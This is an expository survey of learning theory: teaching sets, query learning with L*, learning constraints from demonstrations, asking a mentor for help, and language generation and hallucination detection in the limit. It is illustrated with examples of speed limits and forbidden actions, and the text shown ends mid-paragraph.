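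Near misses appear in the smallest teaching sets for other classes too. Suppose that five of the machine's 20 safety checks are necessary. One positive example, in which only those five are complete, shows that the other 15 don't matter. Five negative examples, each with just one necessary check incomplete and a different one each time, show that each of the five is necessary. Goldman and Kearns prove that no smaller set works.

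If at most one of 100 actions is forbidden, a single negative example is enough to teach that action 7 is forbidden. Teaching that nothing is forbidden takes all 100 positive examples, because each one rules out only the hypothesis that forbids that action. No class of 101 hypotheses can have a higher teaching dimension, since a teacher never needs more than one example for each wrong hypothesis. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class with this maximum teaching dimension contains one concept whose removal lowers the dimension to 1. Here that concept is "nothing is forbidden".

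Finding a smallest teaching set can be difficult. The teacher needs the fewest examples that together rule out every wrong hypothesis. This is a version of the set cover problem, which no known method solves efficiently in all large cases. The teacher can approximate the smallest set by repeatedly choosing the example that rules out the most remaining wrong hypotheses. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

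### Why random examples are a different matter

The number of random examples a PAC learner needs depends on the VC dimension, which Goldman and Kearns show can be much smaller or much larger than the teaching dimension.

The class in which at most one action is forbidden has a VC dimension of 1. A learner can guess "nothing is forbidden" until it sees a negative example. With 60 random labelled examples, it has at least a 95 percent chance of keeping its error within 5 percent, whether there are 100 actions or a million. A teacher would need a million examples to teach that none of a million actions is forbidden, because it has to rule out every possible exception, whereas the PAC learner is allowed to be wrong about rare actions.

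For the opposite case, imagine 1,024 rules. Each permits one action that no other rule permits, plus a different combination of ten shared actions. The rules cover every possible combination of those ten actions, so the VC dimension is at least 10. But a teacher can identify any rule with one positive example, the action that only that rule permits. A learner that relies on random examples may never see that action.

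### Agreeing on what an omission means

If one concept lies inside another, a teacher can't use positive examples alone to teach the smaller one to a learner that only rules out hypotheses inconsistent with the examples. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) notes that teaching with only one kind of label therefore requires a class in which no concept contains another. A class meets this condition if exactly one of 100 actions is forbidden, but not if it also allows for the possibility that none is.

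The learner can need fewer examples if it knows how the teacher chooses them. In recursive teaching, teacher and learner first set aside the concepts that are easiest to teach. The teacher then has to distinguish each remaining concept only from the others that remain, and the process repeats. When at most one of 100 actions is forbidden, the hypotheses in which an action is forbidden are set aside first, since each takes one negative example. That leaves only "nothing is forbidden", which takes no examples because the teacher would have shown a forbidden action if there were one.

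Preference-based teaching generalizes this idea. Teacher and learner agree on an order of preference among the hypotheses, and the learner chooses the most preferred one that fits the examples. This requires exactly as many examples as recursive teaching for finite classes, but can require far fewer for infinite ones. Gao and colleagues prove that six labelled examples are enough to teach any half-space, the counterpart of a half-plane in any number of dimensions, whereas no fixed number is enough for recursive teaching.

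If the teacher uses only positive examples, the learner must prefer smaller concepts to larger ones that contain them. This is the subset principle, adopted as an agreement between teacher and learner. It greatly reduces the number of examples for some concepts but not for others:

| Concept to teach | Learner that only eliminates hypotheses | Learner that prefers smaller concepts, positives only |
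|---|---|---|
| A speed limit of 60 | 1 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive |
| A box in ten dimensions | 2 positives, 20 negatives | 2 positives |
| Five necessary checks out of 20 | 1 positive, 5 negatives | 1 positive |
| Only action 7 of 100 is forbidden | 1 negative | 6 positives |
| None of 100 actions is forbidden | 100 positives | 100 positives |

To teach that action 7 is forbidden with six positive examples, teacher and learner must also agree on an order among the rules that forbid one action, because none of these rules contains another. If the learner guesses that the lowest-numbered unseen action is forbidden, the teacher only has to show actions 1 to 6. Teaching that action 100 is forbidden would take 99 examples.

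Gao and colleagues point out that the examples in a positive teaching set must also form a tell-tale set. "No limit" has no tell-tale, so no preference makes it teachable with finitely many positive examples. With negative examples, it becomes teachable if the learner instead prefers higher limits. The teacher then needs no examples to teach "no limit" and only one negative example, 61, to teach a limit of 60.

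### Ruling out secret codes

Some agreements between teacher and learner amount to cheating. For example, they could use a code in which showing a permitted action means that the next action on the list is forbidden. The teacher could then show action 6 as a positive example to tell the learner that action 7 is forbidden.

Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a test that excludes such codes. If a learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing some examples, it must still choose that hypothesis after seeing any further examples that fit it. The code fails because action 6 alone means that 7 is forbidden, and action 20 alone means that 21 is forbidden. A learner that sees both actions would have to choose both hypotheses, but it can choose only one. Preference-based teaching passes because extra examples that fit the chosen hypothesis can't make a more preferred one fit again.

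In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019), Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles studied how few examples a teacher can use and still pass this test. Their non-clashing teaching requires that, of any two concepts, at least one contradicts an example used to teach the other. It is not known whether this ever requires more examples than the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske settled the question for one family of classes in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026). Each class in this family can be drawn as a road map on which roads meet only at junctions, and each concept is a junction together with all its immediate neighbours. Two examples, each positive or negative, are always enough to teach such a concept, but a teacher limited to positive examples may need four.

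The map that requires four examples has a central junction with four others in a ring around it. The central junction's concept contains all five junctions, and each of the other concepts leaves out exactly one junction in the ring. This is the same problem as teaching that nothing is forbidden, but with four actions instead of 100. Even the convention that uses the fewest examples must show all four.

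### How people choose examples to teach with

People seem to use conventions like these without agreeing on them explicitly. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the process with two equations. For examples d and a hypothesis h:

- P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α
- P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, and the parameter α sets how strong that preference is. The learner applies Bayes' rule, knowing that the teacher chooses this way. Shafto and colleagues call this pedagogical sampling. The teacher's equation and the learner's equation depend on each other, so Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling and apply the two in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

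Suppose there are ten speeds, any of which may be the limit, and the learner sees one example, speed 4. If the example is a random draw from the permitted speeds, a limit of 4 has a probability of 23 percent. With α = 1, a teacher who expects the learner to reason this way and wants to teach a limit of 4 will show speed 4 with probability 37 percent instead of 25 percent. A learner who expects such a teacher will give a limit of 4 a probability of 33 percent. Further rounds of this reasoning push both probabilities towards 100 percent. In the end, the teacher always shows the fastest permitted speed, and the learner always takes it to be the limit.

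Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach the position of a rectangle by choosing two points. Adjusted for area, 87 percent of the positive points were in the corners of the rectangle and 97 percent of the negative points were close to its boundary. Other students saw two positive points that they believed a teacher had chosen. They tended to draw rectangles with these points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The model was less accurate when one point was positive and the other negative. Then only students who had already played the teacher tended to put the positive point in a corner.

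### Showing a task and simply doing it

A demonstrator can teach in the same way by choosing an informative route. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal, and analysed 58 of them. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and participants lost two points for stepping on a dangerous one. All participants knew which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also knew that someone else would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

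People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. A route that crosses orange and purple repeatedly but avoids cyan suggests that cyan is dangerous, although nobody has stepped on it. The two groups earned about the same number of points. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned the tiles' values more accurately from the people who were showing the task, even though it assumed they were only doing it.

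### When the demonstrator isn't teaching

A learner that assumes it is being taught will read too much into the behaviour of somebody who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person walk along a pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who isn't teaching might choose the pavement half the time even if the grass is allowed. If the robot started with even odds, it should now assign a probability of one third to the grass being allowed. But a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught concludes that the grass is forbidden.

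People make this mistake too. Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three examples of a category of lines and asked which other lines belonged to it. Some of the examples came from teachers, who tended to include a short line and a long one, and others were random. People generalized most narrowly when they believed a teacher had chosen examples that were actually random.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better, on average, than a robot that fails to notice one. The proof compares three situations:

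1. A robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with somebody who is merely acting, because the teacher adapts to that robot.
2. With somebody who is merely acting, it also does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because its assumption is correct.
3. So its result with a teacher is at least as good as the other robot's result with somebody who is merely acting.

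This means the robot that doesn't expect teaching has the better worst case, but the other robot could still be the better choice if most people teach. In theory, a robot that expects teaching should do better with real teachers. Milli and Dragan tested this on the data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. The robot that expected teaching did slightly worse even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70 percent of those people behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of somebody just doing the task. Simulating this mixture accounted for only part of the gap, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

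A learner that assumes the wrong teaching convention can become too strict or too permissive, depending on the convention. If it expects to see the fastest permitted speed but watches an ordinary law-abiding commuter, the limit it sets may be too low but never too high. If it expects a teacher to point out any forbidden action but receives only recordings of people working, it will conclude that nothing is forbidden.

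## Asking questions instead of being shown negative examples

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to guess what a teacher meant by leaving something out. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question, two of which matter most here. In a membership query, the learner picks an item and asks whether it belongs to the target. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole hypothesis. If it is wrong, the reply includes a counterexample, an item on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

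If the speed limit is 60 and the learner proposes 50, the counterexample is a permitted speed from 51 to 60. If the learner proposes "no limit", the counterexample must be a forbidden speed, which a text never contains. Suppose it is 90. The limit is then somewhere from 1 to 89, and the learner can find it with at most seven membership queries by repeatedly halving the range. If there is no limit, the first reply is "yes" and the learner can stop. Gold's theorem rules out learning this class from a text, but a learner that can ask questions needs only a few to find the right answer, and it knows when it has finished.

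When only ten limits are possible, membership queries alone are enough. The learner first asks whether 6 is permitted, which leaves five possible limits either way, and it needs at most four questions in total.

### When each question rules out one possibility

Membership queries can be as slow as being shown examples. If at most one of 100 actions is forbidden, the learner has to ask about all 100 to learn that none is, just as a teacher would have to show all 100.

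An equivalence query gets the same result in one step. The learner proposes "nothing is forbidden", and the reply is either "yes" or the forbidden action. But whoever answers must already know the rule or check all 100 actions.

The saving also depends on what the learner may propose. If exactly one action is forbidden, the class no longer includes "nothing is forbidden". A learner restricted to the class might propose "only 7 is forbidden" and get 7 back as the counterexample. That rules out only that one proposal, so the learner could need 99 queries. Angluin describes a better strategy for a learner that may propose any set, which is to propose the set of items that more than half of the remaining hypotheses accept. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those hypotheses, so the learner needs at most ten queries for a thousand hypotheses.

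### Learning a machine's rule with L*

Gold proved that the regular languages can't be identified from positive examples alone. The regular languages are those that finite automata recognize. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence one step at a time, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gave an algorithm, L*, that learns any regular language exactly by using both membership and equivalence queries.

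Take a workshop machine with two possible actions. "Press" switches it on or off, and "reach" means putting a hand inside. The machine starts off, and a sequence of actions is permitted if nobody ever reaches in while the machine is on. An automaton for this rule needs three states: off, on, and rule broken. The steps below follow the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes:

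1. The learner asks about doing nothing, about "press" and about "reach". All three are permitted, so it has no reason to distinguish any states. It proposes an automaton with one state, which permits everything.
2. The teacher replies with the counterexample "press, reach". Reaching is permitted at the start but not after pressing, so pressing must lead to a second state. The learner keeps "reach" as a test for telling states apart.
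3. The learner tries each action from each state it knows and applies the test. After "press, press", reaching is permitted again, so the machine is back in its first state. The sequence "press, reach" is forbidden whether or not another "reach" follows, so it leads to a third state.
4. From the third state, both actions lead back to the third state. The learner proposes the resulting automaton, and the teacher says that it is right.

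The learner has now found these states:

| Sequence so far | Permitted? | Still permitted if "reach" comes next? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Press | Yes | No | On |
| Press, reach | No | No | Rule broken |

This takes ten membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, each counterexample reveals at least one new state, and the learner never creates more states than the smallest correct automaton has. If that automaton has m states, there are k possible actions, and the longest counterexample has n steps, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and about this many membership queries:

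- m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n

For a rule with 100 states, two actions and counterexamples of up to 1,000 steps, this comes to about 31,000.

Membership queries alone cannot identify a regular language, according to a lecture page from the University of Warsaw, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. The workshop rule, for example, might have an exception after the hundredth press. Equivalence queries alone are enough in principle, since the learner can propose every automaton in turn, but this can take an enormous number of queries.

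L* needs counterexamples to be fast. Suppose a lock opens only for one code of 20 binary digits, a rule that an automaton with 22 states can check. Angluin proves that if the learner gets only "yes" or "no" answers to both kinds of query, it may need 1,048,575 queries. With counterexamples, it can propose that no code opens the lock and receive the correct code as the counterexample.

### When nobody can check a whole hypothesis

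Angluin doubts that a human expert could answer equivalence queries reliably, and suggests testing each proposal on random labelled examples instead. An example that contradicts the proposal serves as the counterexample, and the learner stops if there is none. For 5 percent error with 95 percent confidence, about 74 examples are enough to test the first proposal, and each later proposal needs about 14 more than the one before.

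The result is then only approximately right, so rare dangers are a problem again. L*'s first hypothesis in the workshop is that every sequence is permitted. If one random sequence in a thousand breaks the rule, there is a 93 percent chance that 74 random examples will all fit this hypothesis, in which case the learner will stop with it.

### Valiant's original model

In Valiant's 1984 paper, which introduced PAC learning, the learner receives random positive examples and can also make membership queries, which ask whether a chosen example is positive. Its final rule must never accept a negative example. Valiant included the random positive examples because queries alone could leave the learner searching for a positive example that is as hard to find as the code to a lock.

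One of Valiant's algorithms combines positive examples with questions. Suppose the machine with 20 safety checks may start when any one of three sets of checks is complete, so completing more checks never makes starting forbidden. The learner takes a positive example, such as a permitted start with 12 checks complete, and asks whether the machine could still start without the first of them. It drops the check if the answer is yes and keeps it if the answer is no, then does the same for each of the other checks in turn. The remaining checks are sufficient for a start, and none of them can be dropped.

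Every example that gets a "no" is a near miss that the learner made itself. The learner repeats the process whenever a new positive example doesn't fit any set it has found. For 5 percent error with 95 percent confidence, Valiant's bounds are 240 positive examples and 60 questions.

In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues were the first to determine which classes are learnable in this model, for items described by d yes-or-no features. They counted examples and questions but not computing time, and let the learner output any set.

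To certify a sample of positive examples, the learner asks a series of questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, until every hypothesis that fits the answers contains the whole sample. A class is learnable exactly when every possible positive sample can be certified with a number of questions that grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

With speed limits, asking about the fastest speed in a sample is enough to certify the whole sample, because if 52 is permitted, so are 30 and 45. If at most one action is forbidden, certifying a sample that contains every action requires asking about every action. Twenty features can describe more than a million actions, and each further feature doubles the number, so this class isn't learnable.

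Short certificates are enough because the learner can output the closure of the answers, which never includes anything forbidden and probably covers most of what is permitted. A short series of questions has a limited number of possible outcomes, so the learner could output only a few different rules, and a rule that misses much of the permitted behaviour is unlikely to cover a large random sample.

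### Between PAC learning and positive examples alone

Valiant's model lies strictly between two others. Every class learnable in it is also PAC learnable from positive and negative examples, but the forbidden-action class is PAC learnable from such examples and not learnable in Valiant's model. This is because Valiant's learner, unlike a PAC learner, is not allowed to overlook a rare exception.

Everything learnable from positive examples alone is also learnable in Valiant's model, but here too the reverse is false. The following example restates one of Hanneke and colleagues' classes. Suppose one of a million numbered actions is forbidden, and a dial may be set only to that action's number or higher. The positive examples might all be ordinary actions, which reveal almost nothing about which one is forbidden. But the learner can find the number by asking at most 20 questions about which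 dial settings are allowed.

Without such a clue, questions don't make the infinite version of the forbidden-action class learnable. Suppose one of a million actions, chosen at random, is forbidden, and the positive examples are spread evenly over the others. A learner with 1,000 examples and 1,000 questions has about a 0.1 percent chance of asking about the forbidden action. If it doesn't ask about that action, it can reject it only by guessing. If it may reject no more than 5 percent of the permitted actions, its overall chance of success is about 5 percent. More examples and questions don't help, because the same argument works with more actions.

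Half-planes are the most useful class that questions make learnable. Instead of outputting the convex hull of its examples, which can have any number of corners, the learner can use questions to find a suitable triangle:

1. Pick a corner of the hull and extend the two sides that meet there.
2. Add a third line so that the three form a triangle around all the examples.
3. Ask whether the triangle's three corners are permitted. If they are, so is everything inside it, because a half-plane contains the straight line between any two of its points.
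4. If not, try another corner of the hull.

The corner of the hull nearest the edge of the permitted region always works, because neither side of the hull at that corner leads towards the edge, so the learner can extend both without crossing it. Triangles are simple enough that a limited number of examples suffices, whatever the distribution.

Hanneke and colleagues extend this to any number of dimensions d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows as d³, and requiring higher accuracy barely increases it. No known algorithm also keeps the computing time manageable.

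The method fails if every measurement is a yes-or-no feature. A weighted sum of such features can forbid any single combination and permit all the others, so the learner again faces the problem of finding one forbidden action. With continuous measurements, the learner can ask about points between the combinations, and these questions make the class learnable. But a person may have no sensible answer when asked about an in-between case, such as a machine whose guard is 40 percent fitted.

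### Asking about an action and trying it

The theory treats a membership query as a single step, regardless of how the learner gets the answer. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that L* has many applications in system design and verification, where a query can often be a harmless test run. In the workshop, four of the ten membership queries concern forbidden sequences, and a learner that tried these out instead of asking would put a hand into a running machine each time.

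*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can't safely learn by trial and error. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Standard online learning requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which would allow a thousand fatal mistakes in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues instead require that the total chance of catastrophe approach the mentor's. They also assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

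Even then, they prove that in general a learner must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, both the extra risk and the rate of asking can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments in which an action can permanently change what happens later. It gives a weaker guarantee, that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps.

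These guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, who may be wrong. Wrong answers especially harm a learner that asks efficiently, because it relies heavily on each one. Suppose there are ten possible speeds and the limit is 4, but the mentor mistakenly says that 6 is permitted. The learner then asks about 8 and 7, hears correctly that both are forbidden, and concludes that the limit is 6. This limit fits all three answers, but the learner now permits 5 and 6, which are both forbidden.

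Asking three people and taking the majority reduces a 10 percent error rate to 2.8 percent, but only if their mistakes are independent. People who all find a case unfamiliar may misjudge it in the same way. Efficient questions also tend to be odd. In the workshop, L* queries the sequence "press, reach, press, reach". Somebody who thinks only about the last step would call this permitted, since the machine is off by then, and L* would add a fourth state that the real rule doesn't have.

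Some questions are hard to pose. Angluin gives the example of a program that would have to produce a realistic X-ray showing a particular feature of a tumour in order to ask a doctor about it. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (October 2026) reports that work on learning constraints from noisy data is recent and still lacks a clearly defined realistic use. It cites only one study of users who can't answer certain queries.

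### Choosing questions to learn constraints

Questions can also correct a learner that has become too strict. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few valid solutions to a puzzle or scheduling problem and collects the constraints they all satisfy. If two solved 4 × 4 Sudoku grids both happened to have four different numbers on the main diagonal, the program would treat this as a rule.

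To test it, the program looks for a grid that breaks the suspected rule but satisfies the others, and asks whether that grid is valid. If the answer is yes, the diagonal rule was a coincidence. Before giving up on the rule, the program checks whether a similar one holds for some smaller group of cells. In experiments on a range of problems, Balafas and colleagues found that this questioning was crucial for recovering accurate models from few examples, and that the number of queries remained manageable.

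In robotics, the question can be a request for a demonstration. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), a program chooses a start and a goal, and a demonstrator shows a safe route between them. The program assumes that no small change could improve the route without breaking a constraint. A detour with no other explanation therefore reveals where the route touches the edge of a forbidden region.

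The program uses these points of contact to estimate the whole edge and how uncertain the estimate is in each place. It generates several possible edges that fit the data and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then chooses a start and a goal so that the route between them will probably touch the real edge near that point. The method needs no demonstrations that break a constraint.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle, a simulated quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state, and a real robot arm with seven joints. It learned the constraints more accurately than one that chose starts and goals at random. On the arm, it mistook less free space for obstacles and less obstacle space for free space.

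## Generating valid examples without identifying the concept

Labelling items and answering questions both require someone who knows the rule. A learner that only has to produce new permitted items can often do without that person. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this task generation in the limit. As in Gold's setting, an adversary picks a target from a list of hypotheses known to the learner and reveals the target's members one at a time. After each example, the learner outputs an item instead of guessing a hypothesis, and it gets no feedback on whether the item is valid. It succeeds if, from some finite point on, every output belongs to the target and isn't among the examples so far. Every hypothesis must be an infinite set, since otherwise the learner could run out of new items.

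"Language Generation in the Limit" (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that a single algorithm eventually generates only valid, unseen examples for every countable list of infinite languages and every text. For example, suppose that at most one of infinitely many numbered actions is forbidden. No learner can identify this class from a text, but a learner can generate from it by outputting, after t examples, the lowest-numbered unseen action above t. If action 7 is forbidden, the learner can output it only in the first six steps. The learner never finds out which action is forbidden, or whether any is, but it doesn't need to because it can choose outputs that avoid the doubtful cases.

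### The algorithm

A learner can sometimes generate valid examples using only the closure. Suppose the hypotheses are sequences of evenly spaced integers, another class that no learner can identify, and the first two examples are 5 and 11. The spacing must divide 6, so the target also contains 17, 23, 29 and so on, and the learner can keep outputting these numbers.

In other classes, the closure contains only the examples already seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add an arbitrary finite set of extra integers to each upward sequence. The examples so far might all be extras, so no unseen integer is certain to be valid. A learner can still succeed by continuing the sequence from the two largest examples. If these are 50 and 60, it outputs 70. This always works once two members of the sequence larger than every extra have appeared in the text.

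The general algorithm doesn't depend on a trick for each class. It can't simply use the first hypothesis on the list that fits, which may be too broad. It looks instead for critical hypotheses. A hypothesis is critical if it meets two conditions:

- it contains every example so far
- it lies inside every earlier hypothesis on the list that also contains them

After t examples, the learner considers the first t hypotheses, takes the last critical one among them and outputs its lowest unseen member.

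Suppose the target is the even numbers, and the list begins with these six sets: all whole numbers from 1, the multiples of 3, the even numbers, the multiples of 6, the multiples of 4, and the even numbers from 6 up.

| New example | Hypotheses considered that fit | Last critical hypothesis | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All numbers | All numbers | 1 | No |
| 24 | All numbers; multiples of 3 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
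| 6 | All numbers; multiples of 3; even numbers | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 18 | All numbers; multiples of 3; even numbers; multiples of 6 | Multiples of 6 | 30 | Yes |
| 10 | All numbers; even numbers | Even numbers | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | All numbers; even numbers; even numbers from 6 up | Even numbers from 6 up | 14 | Yes |

At the third step the target fits but isn't critical, because it isn't a subset of the multiples of 3. The example 10 rules out the multiples of 3, and the target is critical from then on.

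The same thing happens on any list, because only finitely many hypotheses come before the target, and the text eventually refutes each one that doesn't contain it. The target then stays critical. Any critical hypothesis further down the list lies inside the target by definition. The learner can therefore safely output anything in that hypothesis, although the learner never knows when it has reached this stage.

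A program can't always decide whether one hypothesis is a subset of another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program therefore compares hypotheses only on the first m items, and raises m until it finds an unseen item to output. The comparison may be wrong about items beyond m, but this doesn't affect the output, which is among the first m.

### How much evidence generation needs

If the list of hypotheses is finite, a fixed number of different examples is enough for the learner to start generating valid new ones. Suppose the hypotheses are the even numbers, the primes, and all whole numbers. The even numbers and the primes share only the number 2, so any two different examples rule out at least one of them. The remaining hypotheses have infinitely many members in common, and the learner can output those forever. No fixed number of examples guarantees that the learner can identify the correct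 hypothesis, even when there are only two.

When the list of hypotheses is infinite, an unhelpful order of examples can delay Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm for any length of time. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found another algorithm for which the number of different examples needed depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. However, they prove that no program can do this for every list if it can only check whether given items belong to given hypotheses, even when each list has only two hypotheses.

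*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which classes allow generation, including classes too large to list. It gives each hypothesis a finite witness set of its own members. A hypothesis is active when it fits the examples and its whole witness set has appeared. Generation is possible exactly when there is a choice of witness sets for which the active hypotheses have infinitely many members in common, whatever the examples. A witness set only has to leave the learner something new that every active hypothesis accepts, so it need not rule out smaller concepts as a tell-tale set must.

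For a countable list, one witness per hypothesis is enough, which gives a second proof of the 2024 theorem:

1. Go down the list and give each hypothesis a witness that no earlier hypothesis has. Choose it outside every finite overlap between this hypothesis and any group of earlier ones. There are finitely many such overlaps, so an infinite hypothesis always has members left.
2. Since all the witnesses are different, a finite set of examples makes only finitely many hypotheses active.
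3. Suppose the active hypotheses had only a finite overlap. The witness of the last one on the list would then lie outside that overlap. But this witness is one of the examples, and every active hypothesis contains all the examples, so it must lie inside.

Some classes fail the condition. If the permitted actions could be any infinite set whatever, no learner can generate from the class.

### Why the output can become so narrow

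The algorithm keeps moving down the list because it can't determine which critical hypothesis is the target. As a result, it can end up generating only a tiny part of the valid examples.

Suppose the first hypothesis is that every numbered action is permitted. The hypotheses after it are narrower, and the nth of these permits only actions 1 to n and every action whose number is a power of two. In fact every action is permitted, and a demonstrator performs action 1 twice, then action 2 twice, and so on. When the demonstrator has reached action 100, the last critical hypothesis is "1 to 100 and the powers of two", so the learner outputs action 128. When the demonstrator has reached action 200, the learner outputs action 256. The learner only ever outputs powers of two, which make up 10 of the first 1,000 actions and 20 of the first million.

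All these outputs are valid, so the learner meets the definition of success. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the narrowing to mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They leave open whether a learner could avoid this narrowing.

### Covering the whole target

Kalavasis and colleagues study this question by letting the learner have a range of possible outputs at any moment, as a language model does. The learner generates with breadth if its range eventually includes every unseen member of the target. They prove that a learner can combine breadth with validity only if the class is identifiable, and most classes of interest are not.

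The reason is that such a learner would supply its own negative examples. Once its range matches the unseen part of the target, an unseen item is permitted exactly when the learner could output it. A second learner could check items this way instead of using an informant's labels, and identify the target by enumeration. The argument requires a program that can determine whether a given item is in the range. Such a program exists for any system that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including language models. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) later proved the result for every generator.

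Approximate breadth is a weaker requirement that lets the range leave out finitely many permitted items. It is achievable for some classes that no learner can identify. For example, if at most one action is forbidden, the learner can offer every unseen action except the lowest-numbered one. If action 7 is forbidden, the learner eventually offers exactly the right range. If nothing is forbidden, it always leaves out one permitted action, which keeps changing. This constant change is unavoidable because, as Kalavasis and colleagues prove, a learner whose range must eventually stop changing can achieve approximate breadth only for identifiable classes.

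In the example with powers of two, even approximate breadth is impossible. An adversary can show actions permitted by "1 to 100 and the powers of two" until the learner's range lies inside that rule. The adversary then shows action 101, switches to a wider rule that permits everything shown so far, and repeats this forever. Every action eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for "everything is permitted", but the learner's range repeatedly falls inside a rule that leaves out infinitely many actions. The regular languages don't allow approximate breadth either. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached a similar negative result for a learner that must be able to stop looking at examples and then list everything that remains.

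These results concern what a learner could output at one moment, but over an endless run it can cover much more. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that, for every countable list, some learner makes finitely many errors and in the long run outputs at least half of the target, counting its members in a fixed order. No learner can guarantee more than half, because it may not output anything the text has already shown, and an adversary can keep showing the other half before the learner outputs it.

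### What negative examples restore

With an informant, a learner can identify the target in any countable class and then offer all of it. In the powers-of-two example, the learner can offer everything until it sees a forbidden action. If that action is number 17, only the first 16 of the narrower rules remain possible.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a theoretical argument for giving language models negative feedback after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of writing, which serves as positive examples. Afterwards, people or programs rate the model's outputs, and a badly rated output serves as a negative example. The theorem suggests that such feedback can reduce invalid output without narrowing the range of valid output.

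The argument has two weak points. The impossibility result lets the examples come from any probability distribution that covers the target, but a learner that knows more about the distribution may be able to identify its target from positive examples, as Horning's did, and then generate with full breadth. The positive result also relies on an informant that eventually labels every invalid item, whereas human raters see a tiny fraction of them. The label on action 17 was so useful because the possible rules were closely related. If any finite set of actions may be forbidden, learning that 17 is forbidden reveals nothing about 18.

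### Detecting invalid output

An engineer might build a separate program to catch a generator's mistakes instead of improving the generator. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees a text for the target and can check whether any given item is among a generator's possible outputs. The target stands for the set of correct statements, and any output outside it is a hallucination. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the generator can hallucinate.

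Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting whether a generator can produce invalid examples is possible from positive examples exactly when the class is identifiable. If a learner can identify the target, the detector can compare more and more of the generator's possible outputs with the learner's current guess. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify the target by running the detector on each hypothesis in a list, treating the hypothesis as the set of a generator's possible outputs. The examples eventually rule out any hypothesis that omits part of the target, and the detector eventually rejects any that contains something outside it. The first hypothesis on the list to pass both tests is the target.

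With speed limits, the hard case is a car that might drive at any speed. Every speed it might drive at is lawful only if there is no limit, and no detector can work out from every text whether there is a limit.

If a generator has only finitely many possible outputs, a detector can succeed trivially by reporting a problem until all of them have appeared in the text. This answer is right in the limit but useless before then, because the detector treats any output that hasn't yet appeared as invalid.

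With labelled examples, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector reports a problem as soon as it receives an item labelled as invalid that the generator could output. If such an item exists, the informant will eventually present it.

### Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared positive and negative feedback in two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training set had 7,500 maths problems. The models made eight attempts at each problem in a batch, and a program checked the answers. One copy of each model learned only from its correct attempts, which training made more likely, and another learned only from its wrong attempts, which training made less likely.

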